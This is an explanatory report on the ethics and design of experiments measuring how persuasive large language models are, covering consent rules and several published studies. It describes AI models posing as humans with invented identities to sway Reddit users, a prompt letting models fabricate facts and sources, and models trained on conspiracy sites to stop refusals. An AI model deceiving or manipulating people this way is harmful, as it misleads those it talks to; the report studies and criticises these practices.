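# Designing consented laboratory studies of how persuasive large language models are

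## How a persuasion experiment works and what research ethics requires of it

A persuasion experiment measures how far a message or conversation changes what people believe, prefer or do. Psychologists and political scientists have long run such experiments on speeches, advertisements and door-to-door canvassing, and researchers have more recently run them on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the usual design, adults agree to take part, rate their opinion on a question, discuss it with a model that the researchers have instructed to argue for one side, and then rate their opinion again. The model is the persuader and the participant is the persuadee. Some studies also give human persuaders the same task as a baseline for comparison.

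Researchers measure how persuasive language models are because a fraudster or propagandist could use a very persuasive one to run thousands of conversations at once. But the experiment also tries to change real people's minds, so it falls under the rules that protect research participants.

### A session from recruitment to debriefing

Most sessions follow roughly the same order. The researchers post the study on a paid panel, a company's pool of people who answer surveys and do small online tasks for money. People who sign up first read a consent page that describes the task, its length, its risks and their right to stop, and then agree to continue. Researchers disagree about how much this page should reveal about the persuader, especially whether it is an AI.

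The participant then reads a statement, for example "The city should close its centre to private cars", and moves a slider between 0 (complete disagreement) and 100 (complete agreement). This scale can detect a shift of a few points that a choice between "agree" and "disagree" would miss.

Next, software assigns the participant at random to a group. People in the treatment group spend some minutes chatting with a model that argues for closing the centre. People in the control group either do nothing between the two ratings or chat with the same model about something neutral, such as cooking. Researchers call the second option an active control. It keeps the time spent typing to a machine the same for both groups, so that only the content of the conversation differs. Everyone then rates the statement again. Finally, in the debriefing, the researchers explain what the study was about and correct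 anything false that the participant heard.

### Random assignment with four people

Suppose only four people take part, and a shuffle of cards puts Ana and Ben in the treatment group and Chloe and Dev in the control group.

| Participant | Group | First rating | Second rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Treatment | 30 | 42 | +12 |
| Ben | Treatment | 60 | 68 | +8 |
| Chloe | Control | 40 | 43 | +3 |
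| Dev | Control | 50 | 51 | +1 |

Ana and Ben moved by 10 points on average, but the model did not cause all of that change, since Chloe and Dev moved by 2 points without hearing any argument. Perhaps they thought the question over again, or perhaps they guessed what the researchers hoped to see and answered accordingly, which is called a demand effect. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups, here 10 − 2 = 8 points.

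The control group lets researchers estimate how Ana and Ben would have answered without the conversation, which nobody can observe. This works only if the groups are alike to begin with. If participants chose their own group, people already curious about car-free streets might pick the conversation about them, and researchers could not separate the effect of the argument from that of the curiosity. Random assignment prevents this, but with only four people the groups can still differ considerably by chance. Another shuffle might have put Ana and Chloe, the two sceptics, in the treatment group. If the conversation still added 10 points and the control task 2, the second ratings would average 45 in the treatment group and 57 in the control group. The model would then seem to have put people off, even though it had persuaded both of its partners. Researchers guard against this by taking the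 first rating into account and by recruiting hundreds or thousands of people, so that chance differences between the groups mostly even out.

### The Belmont principles

Rules for research on people grew out of cases in which researchers did great harm. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, American investigators followed the course of the disease in poor, rural Black men and kept them from effective treatment long after it became generally available. In 1974 Congress created a national commission to identify the principles that research on people should follow, and the commission's Belmont Report appeared in 1979. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) hosts the text online as *Read the Belmont Report*.

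The commission settled on three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing a study's risks against its benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burden of being studied. The commission warned against choosing people because they are easily available or because of their "manipulability" when the research question gives no reason to. A persuasion researcher may well have such a reason, since manipulability can be what the study is about. Even then, the commission would require the researcher to show that involving vulnerable people is appropriate.

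The Belmont Report derives informed consent from respect for persons and divides it into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Consent is voluntary only if it is obtained without threats or excessive rewards, which limits how much a study can pay members of a paid panel. The report acknowledges that it is "impossible to state precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins". That passage is about pressure to join a study, but the same difficulty arises in distinguishing persuasion from manipulation within one.

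Fully informing participants is difficult in persuasion research, because people who know exactly what is being tested may answer differently. The Belmont Report permits incomplete disclosure only if it is truly necessary to the research, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing participants, where appropriate, and for sending them the results. Researchers may never hide a risk to win someone's cooperation, or withhold information merely because disclosing it is inconvenient. They must also answer direct questions about the research truthfully. The report, published in 1979, was not written with AI persuaders in mind, but this requirement seems to apply when a participant asks the persuader whether it is a machine.

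### The Common Rule

The binding US regulation is the Common Rule, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) as *Protection of Human Subjects*. It covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so a company that studies its own chatbot with its own money can fall outside it. Many universities, however, apply the rule to all their research on people.

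Many of the rule's requirements depend on whether a study involves more than minimal risk. Risk is minimal when the harm or discomfort that researchers anticipate is no more likely and no more severe than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. People regularly encounter advertisements, election campaigns and arguments with relatives, so ten minutes of argument about car-free streets easily meets this standard, but an hour of skilled pressure on a patient to stop taking a medicine does not. If persuasive chatbots become a normal part of life, more of what they do will count as minimal risk under a literal reading of the standard.

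The Common Rule requires researchers to give people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. This includes the study's purpose, length and procedures, any foreseeable risks, how confidential the records will be, and the right to leave at any time without penalty. An ethics board may let researchers omit or change some of these items, such as the exact purpose, but only if the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably go ahead otherwise, and the change does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must supply the missing information afterwards. The reasonable-person standard still applies when items are omitted or changed, and a board can set it aside only by waiving consent altogether, under the same conditions.

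Many short persuasion experiments can qualify for the exemption for "benign behavioral interventions", which has lighter requirements. It covers studies in which adults agree in advance to the intervention and to the collection of their answers. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to do significant lasting harm, and the researchers must have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples include playing an online game and dividing a small sum of cash with someone else. The answers must also be anonymous or harmless if leaked, or a board must review how the researchers protect them.

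A study that deceives participants about its nature or purpose can still use this exemption, but only if they authorise the deception beforehand. Researchers have to tell participants that they will be unaware of or misled about the study's nature or purpose, and participants have to agree to this. The consent page doesn't have to say what the researchers are hiding or misrepresenting.

*Attachment B* (2017), a nonbinding recommendation from an HHS advisory committee, interprets these conditions. The committee takes "brief" to mean a few minutes to a few hours on a single day, though data collection may continue for longer. A ten-minute chat with a follow-up survey a month later would therefore fit, but a month of daily chats probably would not. In one example, nursing-home staff play music in patients' rooms every night for two weeks, which is harmless but too long to qualify. In another,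 which involves deception, students use a simulated dating app, knowing that the researchers are withholding something, and a member of the research team posing as a date rejects them. The committee would not exempt this study despite the students' agreement, because many of them would feel shame or humiliation, and might feel it again at the debriefing.

Most benign interventions have no lasting effect, but a successful persuasion experiment may permanently change someone's opinion. Whether that counts as lasting harm depends on the opinion and on how the persuader changed it, and the regulation gives no guidance on either.

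### Psychologists' standards and the Declaration of Helsinki

The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) sets standards that the association can enforce against its members. Standard 8, which Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reprints in full, covers research. It allows deception only when the study's prospective value justifies it and no effective method without deception is feasible, and it forbids deceiving people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Researchers must explain the deception as early as they can, at the latest when data collection ends, and must let participants withdraw their data. They must also take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know participants have, which is demanding when the persuader may have made up a statistic. The association is revising the code,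 and public comment closed in March 2025, according to its convention notice *Ethics Committee Presents*.

Some institutions set more detailed rules. For example, the College of St. Scholastica's *SOP #14 Deception in Research w/ Sample Debriefing Scripts* requires researchers to remove the effects of any false information and to teach participants that false beliefs sometimes survive correction.

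The Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964 and has revised several times, governs medical research. Researchers in other fields often follow it too, particularly outside the United States. It puts participants' rights and interests above the pursuit of knowledge. It requires an independent committee to approve a study before it begins, and it requires researchers to register the study in a public database before recruiting the first participant. The nearest equivalent to this registration in persuasion research is preregistration, a dated public record of hypotheses, measures and planned analysis, though its main purpose is to keep researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the results.

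### What an ethics board decides

In the United States, an institutional review board applies these rules. Under the eCFR text, the board must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution, and no member with a conflicting interest in a study may review it. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. It can also send someone to observe the consent process and suspend a study that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. A single experienced reviewer may approve some minimal-risk studies, but rejecting one requires the full review procedure.

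Before approving a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits and the importance of the knowledge. It must also check that participants are selected fairly and require extra safeguards for people vulnerable to undue influence. The board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the results among the risks of the research. If a study showed how to make a chatbot twice as persuasive, the danger that someone else might use the method would therefore not be a reason to refuse approval.

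An exempt study is free of most of the Common Rule's requirements, including full board review, as long as it meets the conditions of its category. The researchers still have their professional duties, and at most universities an ethics office decides whether the exemption applies. A study that does not qualify goes to the board for review and may still be approved.

### Why the most worrying influence is the hardest to study

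Romance scammers and covert propagandists hide who is talking, lie, target people who are lonely or confused, and may spend weeks on them before asking for their savings or their vote. Nearly all of these tactics conflict with a research ethics rule. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) limits deception to studies of no more than minimal risk and prohibits deceiving people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. Knowing that they are talking to a machine, or to something that may lie to them, would affect many people's willingness.

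*Informed consent is central to research ethics*, an essay by Trott from May 2025, describes an experiment on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Researchers from the University of Zurich had language models pose as ordinary users with invented identities, including that of a Black man, without telling the forum's members that they were in a study. The researchers told the moderators only after the study was over, explaining in an email that disclosing the use of AI would have made it unfeasible. They also argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Trott grants that a realistic version would be very hard to run with consent, but he denies that this makes it worth running, and he points out that the team did to strangers what it was worried about. His objection is strong, but the researchers were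 also right about feasibility, and everyone who does ask for consent faces the same problem.

Researchers who ask for consent have to decide how much of each feature of real manipulation to keep. If they want the model to lie, they can choose a trivial subject and correct every participant at the end, but they will then have measured how well it lies about trivial things. Telling participants that the persuader is an AI protects them, but it may also make them warier than the target of a covert campaign would be. An ethics board will let participants risk a few dollars far more readily than their savings, although people may well be more careful with their savings.

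## Consent and what participants are told

Researchers can test whether people become harder to persuade once they know that the persuader is an AI, and the result affects how they should write a consent page. If knowing makes no difference, they can tell participants everything about the persuader without making the study less informative. If it makes a large difference, researchers who disclose the AI will misjudge how persuasive a covert campaign could be.

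### From full disclosure to deception

The most open studies tell participants in advance that an AI will try to persuade them. The appendix of *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes one such procedure. The researchers paid Americans $2.50 to chat with GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, and told them to expect a persuasive dialogue with an AI system about subjective claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". They also warned participants that the material might be contentious. If the model may say false things, researchers can add to the consent page that its information may be inaccurate. Participants then know nearly everything a reasonable person would want to know, so there is little left to reveal in the debriefing. However, the researchers are then measuring how well an AI persuades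 people who expect it to try.

Papers don't always make clear how open a study was with its participants. Moore and colleagues write in their ethics statement that they disclosed after the experiment that participants had been talking to a language model, which seems to conflict with the appendix. Perhaps they told people about "an AI system" beforehand and gave the details later. Anyone comparing their results with those of other studies would need to know what participants were told and when.

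Researchers can also tell participants nothing about the persuader. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, told people they were taking part in a public opinion survey and had them read a message in favour of a policy. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had written the message, but one group saw no author's name. In that group, 39% thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. This setting is realistic because people often read text online without seeing who wrote it. However, the average result combines people who had different beliefs about the author. Participants also consent without knowing that an AI wrote the message, which might have mattered to some of them, and they learn this only at the end.

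Researchers usually have to lie to participants to study what happens when people believe they are talking to a person. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) told some participants that they would chat with a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. These participants actually chatted with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. To make the lie believable, the researchers used elaborate backstories, delayed replies and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours.

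The researchers recruited only people who had told the panel company Prolific that they would accept deceptive studies. They instructed the model to admit that it was an AI if anyone asked, which fits the Belmont Report's rule that researchers must answer direct questions truthfully. Afterwards they debriefed all participants and offered to delete their data. But people who accept deception in general don't know what a particular study will deceive them about. Someone might accept being misled about the purpose of a memory test and still object to confiding in a fictitious social worker.

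### Labels on written messages

Gallegos and colleagues tested the effect of authorship labels alone. In July 2024, they gave 1,601 Americans a message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same message, but the researchers attributed it to an expert AI model, a human policy expert, or no one. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. This figure may overstate the persuasive effect because it compares support before and after the message without a control group, but this problem does not affect the comparison between labels.

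Support rose by about one point less under the AI label than under the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more). The difference between the AI label and no label was only 0.11 points. The experiment therefore makes a large penalty for AI authorship unlikely, but a penalty of one or two points would fit the data. When the researchers excluded people who had not believed the label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants responded more negatively to the AI label, by about 3 points compared with the human label.

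The researchers deliberately chose policies that few people hold strong views on, and they asked GPT-4o for arguments based on evidence and expert endorsement. They suggest that such arguments may be equally persuasive whoever makes them, and that an AI label might weaken a personal story more. This seems plausible, since readers can judge a statistic partly on its merits, but an AI has no childhood or illness to describe.

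Earlier studies mostly asked people to rate messages, and found somewhat more of a penalty for disclosing AI authorship. *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023) reported a small preference for human-written health messages among people who knew the source, although the label did not significantly change how they ranked the messages. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) covers several conflicting results. In one study, people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI, especially if the alternative was a human expert. In another, people were more willing to act on a model's advice than on a lawyer's, but only when the source was hidden. A third found hardly any labelling penalty for messages tailored to the reader's personality. Gallegos and colleagues point out that ratings of a message's quality do not necessarily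 track how far it changes opinions, so a reader may rate a text lower because an AI wrote it and still be persuaded by it.

### Conversations with a supposed human

People may argue back differently with a machine. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies he ran with a colleague on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They told participants that they were chatting either with an AI or with another participant. In both cases a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's initial position. People argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, and the model persuaded them more.

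Tomaino attributes this to how people see AI. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, and many explained that it could not really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. They saw little point in trying to change its mind, so they argued less, which left their own position less well defended. His essay gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so it is hard to say how much this matters in practice.

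According to the magazine Reason, researchers who ran a debate experiment made a related guess that admitting defeat to an AI hurts people's egos less than admitting it to a human. But they were comparing people by what they believed about their opponent. Unless researchers assign that belief at random, it may be a result of the debate, since someone who has just lost an argument might decide that only a machine could have been so well informed.

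Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because people often hold them firmly. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, failing that, another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against it over two rounds of chat. The researchers varied whether they introduced the model as an AI or as an "expert" and, separately, whether it wrote in a human-like style. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the description nor the style made a significant difference. In a follow-up analysis, the data favoured a model without these two factors by a ratio of more than 500,000 to 1. The ratio is this large partly because the rival model also included every interaction between the factors, and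 such an analysis penalises a model for each term that explains nothing.

It's less certain that participants believed the "expert" was human. In their final comments, 45% of those who had talked to the "expert" clearly described a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. If many people in the expert group assumed they were talking to a machine, the two groups were more alike than intended, which could have reduced or hidden a real difference between them. Boissin and colleagues still found no difference when they excluded the people who had suspected an AI. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5%) than the AI group (42.7%), but the results held when the researchers assumed that the dropouts had not changed their minds.

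Ballot and colleagues adapted this design to conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and lied to participants more explicitly. They recruited people with negative attitudes to the vaccine and expected the AI label to work better, because people might feel less judged by a machine and think it more neutral. Claude wrote the replies under both labels, and a second copy of the model rewrote them in a human-like tone so that the style would not differ. The control group chatted with the model about their experiences with the fire department.

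| Group | Average change in confidence | Share who fell below the midpoint of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Control conversation | +0.8 points | under 1% |
| Model labelled as AI | −7.1 points | 12% |
| Model labelled as human | about −13 points | 18% |

The supposed human was nearly twice as persuasive as the declared AI, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Participants also rated the AI as less neutral and as a greater threat to their freedom to decide, and the difference in perceived neutrality statistically accounted for much of the gap in persuasion. The gap in the last column was not statistically significant.

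The result is less secure because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, all of them, by design, from the group with the human label. Random assignment had made the groups comparable, and this exclusion may have undone that. The researchers acknowledge that the roughly 180 people who remained in that group could have been the most gullible. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, the group's average drop would have been about 9 points instead of 13, close to the 7 points under the AI label. They probably did change their minds somewhat, so some advantage for the human label may well be real, but its size depends heavily on the people excluded from the main analysis.

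The AI label therefore seems to have helped the persuader on exercise, hurt it on COVID-19, and made little difference on policies and on conspiracy theories in general. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their health is involved, and that they have grown more suspicious of chatbots since Boissin's team collected its data. The lie in Ballot's study was also more convincing than the word "expert". Any of these could explain why the results differ. Because the label's effect varies, researchers cannot apply a standard correction to results from a study with full disclosure to estimate how persuasive a hidden AI would be.

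What participants are told about the AI, beyond the fact that it is one, can also affect how persuasive they find it. In the experiment *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers led some participants to see a chatbot as politically biased before it challenged their misconceptions. Participants given the stronger version of this treatment rated the chatbot 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive, and their general trust in AI chatbots fell slightly, by 0.10. A consent page that warns of false information may have a similar effect, since it also gives people a reason to distrust the chatbot. An ethics board may well require the warning anyway, in which case researchers should at least give it to every group.

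### Three answers from ethics review

Studies with similar designs go through different kinds of review. Radboud University's humanities ethics committee approved the COVID-19 study, and Stanford's institutional review board approved the test of labels. But a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) judged Boissin's study to be minimal risk and exempt, even though it also set a model to argue people out of their beliefs and described the model misleadingly to some of them. The decision is defensible, since the conversations were short and relied on accurate information. However, if MIT used the exemption for benign behavioural interventions, participants had to agree in advance to being misled.

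Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had no ethics review for their study. They randomly assigned 835 US residents to one of five groups and asked them to read texts on ten divisive political issues, each for at least 45 seconds, and to rate their agreement before and after each text. In four of the groups, a language model had tailored the texts to the reader's age, ethnicity, political orientation and other traits. The researchers had trained three of these models on pages from conspiracy websites, partly to stop them from refusing to write persuasive texts. They state that no board needed to review the study because it only collected questionnaire data "without any intervention on human participants".

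The Common Rule defines an intervention to include manipulations of participants or their environment for research purposes. A plain questionnaire records opinions that people already have. In this study, the researchers placed a text between two questions to change the second answer, and used random assignment to find out whether it had. The opinions of participants who read texts from the most persuasive models moved about three times as far as those of participants who read neutral texts. The line between informing and intervening can be thin, since ordinary surveys also give people a paragraph of background before a question, but a study whose whole purpose is to compare how strongly different texts change opinions clearly intervenes.

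The team works in France, where the Common Rule does not bind it, and may have had another legal ground for going without review. It also obtained consent twice and debriefed everyone. If the study had taken place at an American university, an ethics office might well have found it exempt, but someone outside the team could have asked what a model trained on conspiracy websites would tell people and how the debriefing would correct it.

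### The experiment on r/changemyview

Unlike the participants in these studies, the Reddit users in the University of Zurich experiment, which Trott criticised, did not know that they were being studied. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

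Many comments relied on invented personal experience. One account claimed to be a man who had been a victim of statutory rape at 15, and described how the woman had targeted him and other boys. Another wrote "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement. A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have seen how talk of "men vs women" hurts vulnerable people. Another posed as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse. The false identities were part of the persuasion, because readers were supposed to give weight to experience that nobody had had.

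The researchers also tailored some of the comments, using a second language model to guess a user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their posting history. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) reports that the team told the models in its instructions that the users had given informed consent and that there was no need to worry about ethics or privacy. The researchers did read every comment before posting it, to make sure it was not harmful.

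The university's ethics commission had seen the plan in 2024. The university later told the press that the commission had called this part of the project exceptionally challenging. The commission advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers neither informed the users nor followed the forum's rule against AI-written comments. Alpert and Adams add that the commission had approved arguments based on values, and that the team moved on to personalised ones without seeking further approval.

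In an unpublished draft, the researchers claimed that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. They measured this with the forum's reward system, in which users credit a comment that has changed their view. Alpert and Adams consider the method weak. The researchers did not control for bots, trolls or deleted posts, and with so much AI-written text on Reddit, their models may sometimes have been persuading other models. A credit is also weak evidence of how far an opinion moved, since nobody measured the opinion beforehand.

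The moderators told the community about the experiment in late April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* describes their dispute with the university. They had filed a complaint and asked the university to stop the researchers from publishing. The ethics commission replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning, but it had no power to block publication. It also considered the risks minimal and the insights important, and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

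Reddit had already removed 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers disclosed. After the moderators' announcement, it suspended the others and issued what 404 Media calls "formal legal demands" against the team. By the end of May the researchers had apologised and said they would not publish, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). Reddit was also increasing its efforts to verify that its users are human.

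### Whether consent would have spoiled the results

The researchers claimed that disclosure was unfeasible and that the subject was important. They also argued that people on r/changemyview ask for arguments against their views. That argument has some force, since users there can't reasonably complain about being contradicted. But they had asked to hear from other people, and the forum had a rule against AI-written comments.

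Critics also disputed that the study did little harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, pointed to the distress expressed in the moderators' thread. Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Such damage affects the whole community, including people who never read any of the comments, and individual consent forms would not have covered it.

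The team could have studied the question in other ways. Alpert and Adams mention that OpenAI used posts from the same forum but recruited testers to evaluate the arguments. This avoids manipulating unsuspecting users, but it doesn't challenge the testers' own cherished opinions. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first. One reader of that article suggested asking the forum's members, in general terms, for permission to break the rules and post deceptively for research, but expected most of them to refuse.

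That expected refusal shows that "unfeasible" can mean two things. Disclosure can ruin a study by changing how participants behave or by leading people to decline to take part. The first is a legitimate reason to withhold information, and Ballot and colleagues dealt with it by recruiting people who had accepted deception in advance. In the second case, the researchers are hiding a fact that would affect people's willingness to participate, which the University of Arizona's policy forbids. The Zurich team probably faced both problems, and its argument about realism answers only the first.

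## Choosing what the AI may argue for

People who consent to an experiment can still leave with a worse opinion than they had before. Researchers therefore restrict what the model may argue for, so that even a very persuasive one does little damage. But this means they learn how persuasive the model is only on harmless subjects, and have to guess how far the result applies to harmful ones.

### Ways to limit the harm

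A simple approach is to choose ordinary policy questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. Whichever way participants move, they end up with an opinion they could defend. But few people care much about such questions, and propagandists often pick subjects people care about deeply.

Researchers can also have the model argue only for true claims, so that anyone it persuades ends up better informed. But the researchers then can't tell how persuasive the model would be when the facts don't support its position.

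If a question has no agreed answer, the model can argue for one side with half of the participants and for the other side with the rest. The sample's average opinion then stays roughly the same, provided the model is equally persuasive in both directions. Moore and colleagues used a variant in which GPT-5 supported the statement if the participant's first rating was 50 or lower and opposed it otherwise, so everyone with a leaning heard the case against it. This design can't reveal whether a model could turn a mild supporter into an extreme one. Balancing the two directions also protects public opinion more than it protects individuals, because someone who has been talked out of a considered view isn't helped by a stranger moving the other way.

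For elections, researchers can recruit voters in places where the outcome is not in doubt, or wait until the polls have closed. Voters in uncompetitive places have probably seen less campaigning than voters in a close race, and have less reason to think hard about their choice.

Most researchers exclude some subjects, such as violence and self-harm. This protects participants better than any other restriction, but it also means that there is no direct evidence about the kinds of persuasion that worry people most.

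### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a model argue only for the truth. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that theory over three rounds of chat, while a control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Because participants supplied the theories themselves, the researchers never had to introduce anyone to a falsehood.

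In *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, the Slovenian version of an MIT Technology Review article, the three researchers give an example of how the model argued. People who doubt the official account of the September 11 attacks often point out that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. The model agreed, but added that, according to the American Institute of Steel Construction, the fuel burns hot enough to make steel lose more than half its strength, which is enough to bring down a tower. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average.

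Belief in the theories fell by about 20%, so someone who started at 80 on the 100-point scale would typically have ended near 64. About a quarter of participants no longer believed their theory afterwards, but *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, in Science News, notes that most still did. The psychologist Robbie Sutton told the magazine that the longings that had drawn people to the theories remained.

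The safeguard depends on the model's claims being true. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of them as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. An MIT committee judged both these experiments and the later study by Boissin's team to be minimal risk and exempt.

The published numbers have since needed correcting. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a file-merging error added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, in which the main analyses cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. The average reduction is still about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan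 and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The main finding therefore looks solid, but exact values should come from the corrected data.

It is harder to say why the model did so well. It may be skilled at persuasion, or it may have succeeded because there are good arguments against most conspiracy theories and it can produce many of them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to let a model argue for a conspiracy theory as well and correct the participants afterwards.

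A later study by some of the same researchers tested what happens when there are few facts to use. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that they recruited 1,514 American adults who held conspiracy beliefs about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The experiments ran soon after each event, when even investigators knew little. Google's Gemini models lowered confidence in the theories by about 7 points compared with a chat about cats and dogs, and did roughly five to seven times as well as a fact sheet with 15 sourced items. When evidence was scarce, the models warned against jumping to conclusions and questioned the participant's own evidence, so their effect can't come entirely from a stock of ready rebuttals. But "arguing towards the truth" is a weaker safeguard in the days after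 an event, because nobody can yet be sure which theories are false.

### What the developers tested in 2024

Two AI companies published persuasion studies of their own models in 2024 and restricted the topics in different ways. For *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, Anthropic chose 28 topics on which it expected few people to have fixed views, including online content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration. Each topic had one claim for and one against, for a total of 56 claims.

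Participants rated a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in its favour, and rated it again. Other participants wrote some of the arguments, in the hope of a bonus for the most persuasive author. Five Claude models wrote the rest, each with four different prompts. Human arguments scored highest, but their lead over those of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was not statistically significant. Most readers changed their rating by one point or not at all.

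One prompt allowed the models to invent facts and sources, and it produced the most persuasive arguments overall. An invented statistic about space ethics is unlikely to hurt anybody, but the same prompt would have been much harder to justify if the topic had been vaccines.

As a control, Anthropic had an older model argue against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Readers' views hardly changed, which Anthropic took as a sign that inattention and random error had not produced the shifts on other topics. The control is a fairly weak test of demand effects, though, since a participant might change their answer on space policy to please the researchers but still refuse to deny that water freezes at 0°C.

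OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the company's safety report on that model, describes two studies on political subjects. OpenAI used them to rate the model under its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for tracking dangerous capabilities. In the first study, participants read articles by GPT-4o or chatted with it about selected political topics, and OpenAI compared the effect with that of articles by professional writers. The AI was not more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive than the human text in three of twelve comparisons, which was enough to put it just inside the "medium" risk level.

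The second study tested GPT-4o's voice. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people about hypothetical party preferences. It included only states where three election forecasters all rated the Senate race as likely, solid or safe for one party, a restriction it mentions only for the voice study. Recordings of the AI shifted opinions 78% as much as recordings of a person did, and live conversations with the AI shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person did. OpenAI rated the voice as low risk.

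Even in a state with a safe Senate race, a persuasion study can affect closer races on the same ballot. In 2024, California and New York had lopsided Senate races but several close House races, and a change in party preference could affect those too. The risk was tiny with 3,800 people spread over several states, but the small sample reduced it at least as much as the choice of states did.

OpenAI reported its voice results as a share of the effect human persuaders had. Results in this form depend less on the choice of topic than results in points do, because when people are easy to persuade on a topic, human persuaders benefit too.

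### Persuading voters during real campaigns

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports preregistered experiments during three national campaigns, for the US presidency in 2024 and for Canada's parliament and Poland's presidency in 2025. Participants in these experiments talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random. A further experiment dealt with a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics.

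According to an AFP report in Vanguard on this study and a related one in Science, the researchers recruited thousands of people on online gig-work platforms and warned them that they would be speaking with an AI. In the US, the models moved supporters of Donald Trump almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, they moved supporters of the opposing side by up to 10 points. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, told AFP that about one in 25 American respondents changed their choice of candidate, as did roughly one in 10 in the other two countries. He added that voting intentions aren't the same as votes.

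These shifts are larger than those researchers usually measure for television-style campaign advertisements. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real political environments.

Randomly assigning which candidate the model argued for was the main protection for the elections themselves. It works fully only if the models arguing for each candidate are equally persuasive. Suppose the model for candidate A moves half of the sample 4 points towards A, and the model for candidate B moves the other half only 2 points towards B. The sample as a whole has then moved 1 point towards A. That can't plausibly decide a national election when the sample is in the thousands, but it might well do so if a platform ran the same experiment on millions of users.

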